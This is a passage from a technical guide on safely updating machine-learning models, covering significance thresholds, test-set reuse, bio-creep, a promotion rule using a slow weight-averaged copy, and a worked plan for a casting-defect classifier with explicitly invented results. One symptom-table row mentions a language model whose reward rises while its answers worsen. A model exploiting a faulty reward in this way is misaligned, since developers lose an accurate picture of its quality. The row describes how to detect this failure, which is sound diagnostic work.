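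If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests that stay valid however often somebody checks the results. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a correction of this kind roughly doubled the threshold for a significant difference. With 400 cases and disagreement on 10% of them, a gap would have to exceed about 6 points to be significant. For an engineer who plans only four tests, each with a 1.25% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 2.5 standard errors, or 4 points.

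Test cases also become less reliable with reuse. The developer learns something about them from each result, so later models may improve on those cases without improving in general. Renggli and colleagues calculated how many labelled cases a developer would need to measure the accuracy of 32 successive models to within 5 points, with 99.99% reliability. The developer would need 2,536 cases if they never saw the results, and 6,279 if they saw whether each model had passed. The smaller number is also enough if the developer sees the results but replaces the test set as soon as a model passes, because every earlier result was a failure and the developer has learned very little from the set.

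Comparing each update only with the previous version can also miss a gradual decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated diagnostic software that its maker updates repeatedly. Their rule accepted an update if it improved either the detection of disease or the avoidance of false alarms, and made the other at most 5 points worse. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Every update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but after 20 updates both measures would be 12.5 points lower. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

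Comparing each update only with the first version can also let performance decline. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The first-version rule performed worst, accepting bad updates as long as they were no worse than the original. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each candidate with every version that has been in use. This prevented most of the decline, but a looser rule, comparing only with the latest version, gave better average performance when the proposals were mostly good.

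These findings suggest the following promotion rule, which compares the starting model, live model and slow copy on the same cases:

1. On the old cases, the interval for the candidate's difference from the starting model, and from every model that has since been in service, must stay above −3 points. The engineer chooses this margin in advance.
2. On the representative new cases, the interval for the candidate's difference from the model now in service must stay above zero.
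3. If the live model and the slow copy both pass, the one with the higher score on the new cases goes into service. If neither passes, the current model stays.

A candidate that fails could still be partly useful. In *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, Ariq and Shahid (2026) try mixtures of the old and new weights, from 0% to 100% new in steps of 5%. They keep the largest share of new weights for which the predictions stay close to the old model's on every held-out old case. This needs no labels. They tested the method on a classifier that recognises activities such as walking from phone sensors. Forgetting fell from 1.0 point to zero, but final accuracy also fell, from 93.0% to 88.5%. Such strict protection was not worth the lost accuracy when there was so little forgetting to prevent. Small accepted changes can also add up, so they recommend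 regularly comparing the model with a fixed reference model.

### A worked plan

Suppose a factory uses a classifier to mark photos of metal castings as sound or defective. Some production lines get new cameras and the others keep the old ones, so the classifier has to work with both. Each round of training has 20 gradient steps. In the first four rounds, every labelled photo from the new cameras comes from the night crew, which casts only a few of the factory's products. The other two crews start labelling in round 5. The cameras photograph every casting whatever the classifier predicts, so the choice of model does not affect which photos arrive.

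If the engineer is certain about round 5, the simplest plan is to store the first four rounds of pictures and wait. Training can then start on a balanced mixture from all three crews, and no choice of decay will protect the model better. A slow copy is more useful if round 5 may be delayed, or if the factory wants to benefit from the early pictures before then.

To choose the decay, the engineer estimates how long the bias will last and how much of it the copy may absorb. In the worst case, the live weights move the full distance in the biased direction at once and stay there. After n steps, the copy has moved a share 1 − βⁿ of that distance. To keep this share at or below q, the decay must be at least

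β = (1 − q)^(1/n)

Four rounds make 80 steps. If the live weights move all at once at the start and the copy may cover a quarter of the distance to them over those steps, β = 0.75^(1/80) ≈ 0.9964. With the same β, the copy covers only 13% of the distance if the live weights move steadily over the 80 steps.

This decay has a half-life of 193 steps, or about ten rounds. If the live model reaches the right weights in round 5, the copy takes about ten more rounds to get halfway to them and 32 to get nine-tenths of the way. A stricter limit of a tenth would raise the half-life to 26 rounds. If the copy updates once per round instead of after every step, β = 0.75^(1/4) ≈ 0.93 meets the original limit.

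The full plan is as follows:

1. Before training, the engineer saves the starting model and assembles two test sets of 400 independent pictures. One comes from the old cameras, and the other from all three crews' work with the new ones. Each set has 200 sound and 200 defective castings, chosen at random within each kind. Without this balance, a classifier that never found a defect could still score 95% on a set with few defects.
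2. In each round, the live model trains on the new pictures mixed with stored old ones. The slow copy follows it with β = 0.9964.
3. The engineer tests the live model on both sets every five steps, to find out whether rounds are ending near the bottom of a temporary drop. These tests guide diagnosis and never promote a model.
4. After rounds 4, 14, 24 and 34, the engineer applies the promotion rule, with intervals of 2.5 standard errors.

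In each round, the live model continues training from its own weights. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried regularly replacing the live weights with the average during ordinary training and found no benefit, because noisy updates soon undid the improvement. They did not test biased first rounds, where restarting from the average might still help.

The next table shows invented results for the first two promotion tests. The starting model is still in service at both tests and scores 94.0% on the old cameras and 81.0% on the new ones. The last two columns show how each candidate's scores differ from the starting model's, in percentage points.

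| Round | Candidate | Old cameras | New cameras | Difference, old | Difference, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Live model | 87.0% | 84.0% | −7.0 ± 3.9 | +3.0 ± 3.9 |
| 4 | Slow copy | 93.5% | 82.5% | −0.5 ± 2.2 | +1.5 ± 2.2 |
| 14 | Live model | 92.5% | 91.0% | −1.5 ± 3.5 | +10.0 ± 4.7 |
| 14 | Slow copy | 93.5% | 87.0% | −0.5 ± 2.2 | +6.0 ± 3.9 |

After round 4, the live model has clearly got worse on the old cameras. The slow copy has kept its old accuracy but hasn't shown a clear improvement on the new cameras, so the starting model stays in service. The slow copy's intervals are narrower because it disagrees with the starting model on only 3% of the pictures, compared with 10% for the live model.

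After round 14, the slow copy passes both conditions and goes into service. The live model is 4 points better on the new cameras, but it may have lost as much as 5 points on the old ones. If the true loss is 1.5 points, about 2,200 old pictures would be enough to show that it is under 3. Labelled old pictures are probably easy to find, so it would be worth making the set larger from the start. The engineer should also draw new test pictures now that a model has passed.

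### If the bias lasts forty rounds

After forty rounds (800 steps), a copy with β = 0.9964 has moved 94% of the distance in the biased direction. Limiting that to 25% would require β = 0.99964, which gives a half-life of about 96 rounds. The copy would then learn hardly anything useful during the whole period.

The engineer should change the data instead. Even a few pictures per round from the other crews give the live model some information about the products it is missing, and reweighting can then increase the influence of those pictures. Until they arrive, it is safer to keep the starting model in service and make at most a small correction, such as moving the classifier's threshold for reporting a defect. The engineer should check even that correction on the representative sample.

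### If the model supplies the labels

A slow teacher only delays the feedback from wrong self-labels, so the engineer should freeze the teacher at first and update it only after it passes a test on human-labelled pictures.

Averaging gives some protection against wrong labels that stay fixed. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a network on small photographs, about 40% of which people had labelled wrongly. The slow copy reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training. But as the learning rate fell, the live model memorised the wrong labels and the copy's accuracy dropped to the same level. Those labels did not depend on the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that feed back into later labels.

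If nobody can label pictures regularly, an alarm based on the model's uncertainty is a partial substitute. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. After each update, they use 1,000 labelled pictures from the old distribution to find the level of uncertainty that best separates right answers from wrong ones. They reset this level each time because self-training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. The alarm goes off when enough new predictions exceed the level to imply that the average error has risen by more than a set tolerance.

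On severely corrupted images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also caught a model that had started giving every picture the same label. But under severe shifts, it failed for methods that adapt only the last layer, until the group replaced uncertainty with the distance from each picture's features to the nearest class representative. The alarm also relies on uncertainty remaining a good enough guide to errors on the new images, which nobody can check without labels. For the factory, it would be a useful addition to a small number of regular human labels, but not a replacement.

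### If the change is permanent

If every line gets a new camera, the classifier no longer needs to work with the old ones. The engineer can then drop the first condition of the promotion rule and judge candidates only on pictures from the new cameras. In the invented results, this would put the live model into service after round 14. The old pictures are still worth keeping for diagnosis, because they may include rare defects that have not yet appeared in the new ones.

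Once pictures from all three crews are arriving, the slow copy can also move faster. A decay of 0.966 gives it a half-life of one round. The engineer can instead copy the live model's weights into the slow copy each time the live model passes a test.

The definition of a defect might also change. If a scratch that used to count as a defect is now acceptable, some old labels are wrong, and a model that has correctly learned the new rule will appear to have forgotten the old one. Somebody then has to relabel or remove the affected pictures in both the test set and the stored training data before the next round.

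### Symptoms and first responses

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the responses below start with steps that are easy to reverse.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old cases drops within a few steps, then recovers | Stability gap | Keep the previous model in service until the recovery, and introduce new data more gradually |
| Accuracy on old cases stays low even after training on mixed data | Lasting harm from early training | Return to earlier weights, keep the data, and make fewer passes over the first examples |
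| Accuracy is high on recent training data but low on the representative sample | Biased selection | Collect random examples from the missing conditions |
| The model stops predicting a class that is still present | Missing training examples or wrong self-labels | Stop self-training, check some labels by hand, and try raising that class's score |
| The live model does well but the slow copy lags far behind | A decay that is too high, or one meant for a different update interval | Recalculate the half-life in rounds and try a faster copy |
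| The slow copy does badly although the starting and live models do well | Outdated batch normalisation averages or a loss barrier | Recompute the averages on representative data, then test mixtures of the two models |
| The live model and slow copy get steadily worse together | A lasting bias or feedback through self-labels | Put the starting model back in service and stop updates until the data have been checked |
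| Every update passes, but the latest model is worse than the first | Comparison with only the previous model | Compare with all the models that have been in service |
| Accuracy falls on old cases and rises on new ones, mostly where the required answers have changed | Concept shift | Relabel the old cases or remove them |
| A language model's reward rises while its answers get worse | A faulty reward, possibly with an anchor that has drifted | Measure the distance from the starting model and have people read a sample of answers |
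| An agent's estimated values rise while its real rewards fall | Errors that feed back through the critic's targets | Let the earlier policy act while the critic trains on the new experience |
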